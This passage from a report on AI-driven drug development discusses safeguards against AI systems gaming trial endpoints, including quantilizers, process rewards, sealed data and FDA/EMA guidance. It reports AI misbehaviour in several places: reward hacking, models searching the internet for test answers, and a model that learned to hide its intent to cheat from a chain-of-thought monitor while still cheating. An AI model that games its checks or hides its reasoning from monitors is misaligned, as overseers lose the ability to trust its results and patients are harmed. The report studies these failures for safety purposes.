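Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible system, in which a company's permitted profit depends on the strength of its evidence. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug does nothing. If a company that spends $10 million on a trial may earn at most $10 million times its e-value, a useless drug will on average bring in no more than the trial cost.

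*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to trials that a company can stop whenever it likes. With a suitable running measure of evidence, a useless drug has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a level of 20, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. A regulator could allow $100 million of profit at the first level and another $1 billion at the second. Each permission would be worth at most $5 million on average to a company with a useless drug, so the two together would be worth no more than the $10 million it paid. The regulator could then give patients early access to a promising drug, as accelerated approval does, without making it profitable for companies to test drugs they know are useless.

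Capping drug profits is still a theoretical proposal, and the FDA does not do it. It also would not solve the endpoint problem, because evidence of an effect on a flawed endpoint would accumulate just as quickly for a drug that exploits the endpoint as for a drug that treats the disease.

### Changing what the AI aims for

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with a range of guesses and updates them as the person gives instructions, makes choices or corrects it. Russell reports theoretical results showing that, under certain assumptions, such an AI does not leave people worse off and has no incentive to stop them from switching it off.

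For example, suppose an AI is considering a higher dose of a drug. It estimates a 70% chance that the higher dose would help patients, which it scores as +10 points, and a 30% chance that it would harm them, which it scores as −10 points. If the AI acts alone, it gains 4 points on average. If it asks doctors first and they always judge correctly, it gains 7, because they reject the dose whenever it would do harm. But if the doctors are right only 60% of the time, it gains 3 by asking and would do better to act alone.

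This is a problem in drug discovery, where even experts judge untested molecules poorly. An assistance game also gives the AI no new information about which surrogate endpoints to trust. Russell also lists unsolved problems, including how an AI should interpret people's mistakes and how it should weigh different people's interests. No one appears to have tested an assistance game in drug development.

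### Searching less hard

In *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor (2016) proposes a simpler approach. A quantilizer ranks the options an ordinary process would produce, such as molecules chemists might propose, and picks at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best. Armstrong's suggestion that an AI stay close to the pattern of past successes has a similar aim.

In the earlier search of 10,000 molecules, the highest scorer was almost certainly one of ten with greatly inflated predictions, and it added only about one month of life on average. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% would choose one of those ten only 10% of the time, and patients would gain about 1.7 months on average. But when the scores can be trusted, the quantilizer does worse than picking the highest scorer. Without those ten molecules, the highest scorer would add 2.7 months and the quantilizer's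 choice about 1.9.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer picking from the top 1% can make any kind of bad outcome at most 100 times as likely as under the ordinary process. This limit is useful if one molecule in 1,000 is misleading, but not if one in 20 is. A real cure might be the single best molecule on the list, and a quantilizer would usually pass over it.

The closest evidence comes from simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues found that keeping a program close to a reference policy reduced reward hacking in several settings, including one where the program chose insulin doses for simulated diabetic patients. Whether this would work in a search for cancer drugs is unknown.

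### Rewarding sound steps

Developers can also reward an AI for each sound step in its work instead of only for the outcome. An agent that plans trials could earn credit for choosing the best existing treatment as the control and for following up patients who stop taking the drug. It would earn nothing extra when a simulated trial succeeded.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that models rewarded only for their final answers got about as many answers right as models rewarded for their reasoning steps, but more often used faulty reasoning to reach them. The equivalent in a drug programme would be a drug that passes its trial for the wrong reason.

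Mathematics is a favourable case because a person can check each step. In a trial protocol, each step may be defensible even though the steps together favour the drug, as in the earlier example where four small choices made a useless drug appear to work. Rewarding steps can also teach an AI to make its reasoning look good. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat.

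### Keeping the score out of reach

The evidence for keeping the measurements and data outside the AI's control is more direct. NIST describes models that searched the internet for the answers to the tests they were taking. When the testing company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the tests, the models' performance fell by about 15%. On another test, agents assigned to fix bugs searched the project's history and found information about later versions of the code. Evaluators therefore have to consider every place where an answer might be.

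NIST counts a result as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This is a sensible rule for a drug company too, because if an AI has changed a scan date, the trial result is unreliable even if nobody can establish why.

In a trial, the company could let the AI read records but not edit them, and have independent staff enter the dates of scans and deaths. It could also hide one laboratory test from the AI and use it only on the final candidates. But if the company keeps sending the AI back until a molecule passes the hidden test, the search will start to select for molecules that pass that test. None of these measures would stop an AI from proposing a drug that changes patients' bodies in a way that improves the trial's endpoint without curing the disease.

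### Trying to prove the agent wrong

A company can ask an agent that analyses data to look for ways its conclusion might be false. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want this to be a condition of publishing research that relies on agents. They argue that a software agent can run its code to see whether it works, while an agent that analyses medical data usually cannot run a new experiment. More analysis then tends to add plausible explanations without ruling any out.

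To illustrate the problem, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent reported that people with 10 extra units of vitamin D in their blood scored 0.045 points lower on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported essentially no difference.

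The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's confidence interval ran from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, so it included the first agent's estimate. Both analyses are compatible with an effect too small for any patient to notice. But someone who read only one report would get a different answer about whether a link exists depending on which report it was.

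Fa and Culjak suggest that journals require authors to submit an analysis that others can run, and that reviewers use agents to try to refute its main claim. They cite POPPER, a system of agents that designs a series of tests of a hypothesis and combines the results using e-values to control the rate of false positives. In a comparison, POPPER performed about as well as doctoral-level biologists at testing hypotheses and took much less time. But it works only on existing data, so flaws in how researchers collected the data can distort its results.

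They support their proposal with an argument and one small demonstration, but they did not test whether the proposal would reduce false claims. Asking an agent to attack a result can also lead it to reject a true finding. In Balani and Panda's experiment, a model asked for brutal criticism almost always dismissed a real effect. A new experiment is a more reliable check than a second agent's opinion. A laboratory can check a claimed mechanism by testing the drug on cells that lack its target, but showing that the drug lengthens life requires a randomised trial that counts deaths.

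### What regulators ask of AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, gives companies seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular job. A company states the question the model will help answer, defines the model's role and assesses the risk of relying on it. It then plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The FDA expects more evidence when the risk is greater.

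The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only save a company work, such as writing a submission, if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

It is unclear whether the draft covers an AI that optimises a trial protocol. The draft's examples do not include protocol design. The choice of control arm and scan dates affects how reliable the results are, which is a reason to think the draft applies. But the draft is about AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision, and a company could argue that a protocol is a plan, not data. The FDA encourages companies to ask if they are unsure.

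The FDA can also review the protocol itself. A reviewer can object to a weak control arm without knowing that an AI chose it, but will find it harder to spot a combination of small choices that an AI selected from thousands of alternatives. It would help reviewers to know how many protocols the AI compared and what it was optimising for, but the draft does not clearly require companies to tell them.

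The exclusion of drug discovery has a similar weakness. In a 2024 paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also treats discovery as low risk, because a poor model mainly costs the company money. That is reasonable if the later trials are an independent check, but less so if the company trained its AI to predict success on the endpoint those trials use. The EMA is stricter about late-stage trials, where it asks companies to specify in advance and freeze any AI model that analyses the data.

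RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, reports that the FDA's Tala Fakhouri said the agency's draft does cover biomarker endpoints derived by AI. These endpoints need particular care if another AI designs the drug. Suppose a program that reads scans was accurate on past drugs but mistakes a certain kind of swelling for tumour shrinkage. An AI that searched for drugs the program would score highly might find one that causes the swelling. Tests on older scans would not reveal the problem, because none of the older drugs caused the swelling.

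In January 2026 the EMA and FDA published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, including judging each use by its risk and keeping to current standards (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The principles are for companies to consider and are much less detailed than the FDA's draft. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the FDA's plans uncertain. Companies and academics have also asked the agency to clarify the goals of a proposed pilot of AI in early trials (RAPS, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*). Under an executive order from September, the FDA now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so searches for newer documents may need that term.

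### What stricter rules cost

Every extra trial delays effective drugs as well as ineffective ones. Suppose companies test 100 drugs. Ten are effective, ten exploit a flawed endpoint and 80 do nothing. Each approved drug goes to 10,000 patients a year, and an effective one adds three months to each patient's life. As before, effective drugs pass any trial 80% of the time, and drugs that exploit the flawed endpoint pass trials that use it just as often. A second trial, which measures survival, takes three years. The table compares three policies over ten years.

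| Policy | Years of life gained | Patients given a drug that does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve after the first trial | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wait for the survival trial | 112,000 | 17,500 |
| Approve after the first trial, then withdraw drugs that fail the survival trial | 172,000 | 317,500 |

Patients lose 88,000 years of life by waiting, compared with approval after one trial. Waiting is worthwhile only if taking a drug that does not work shortens patients' lives by more than about a month on average, whether through side effects or by keeping them from a better treatment. The third policy is better than waiting unless that average loss is more than about ten weeks.

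This favours early approval with a compulsory survival trial, but it assumes that companies finish the trial on time and that the regulator withdraws every drug that fails. Neither has happened reliably with accelerated approvals. Patients may also be reluctant to risk getting a placebo in a trial when they can already buy the drug.

Stricter rules can also keep good drugs from being tested. Suppose an effective drug for a rare disease would earn $25 million if approved, and each trial costs $10 million. If the rules require one trial, the company expects to earn $20 million and spend $10 million. If they require two, it expects to earn $16 million and spend $18 million, so it abandons the drug. A company with a useless drug would expect to lose money even if only one trial were required, so the second trial was not needed to prevent bluffing. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative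 Science* (2023) likewise finds a case where the FDA could loosen its threshold without making useless drugs profitable.

Loosening the rules does not always bring in more good drugs, though. Companies also decide how much evidence to collect, and *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that a looser threshold could in some circumstances make a drug less likely to pass. Prasad and Makary expect the one-trial policy to produce a surge in drug development, but the consumer group Public Citizen objects that they cited no evidence for this. The policy may change little for cancer drugs, which AJMC notes were already more likely to win approval on a single trial.

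The FDA draft allows more uncertainty about drugs for deadly diseases with no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug does more harm there. Many patients have told the agency that they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. This is a good reason to tolerate a higher risk that an ineffective drug passes by chance, but a weaker reason to rely on a doubtful endpoint, because these patients still need the trial to measure something they care about.
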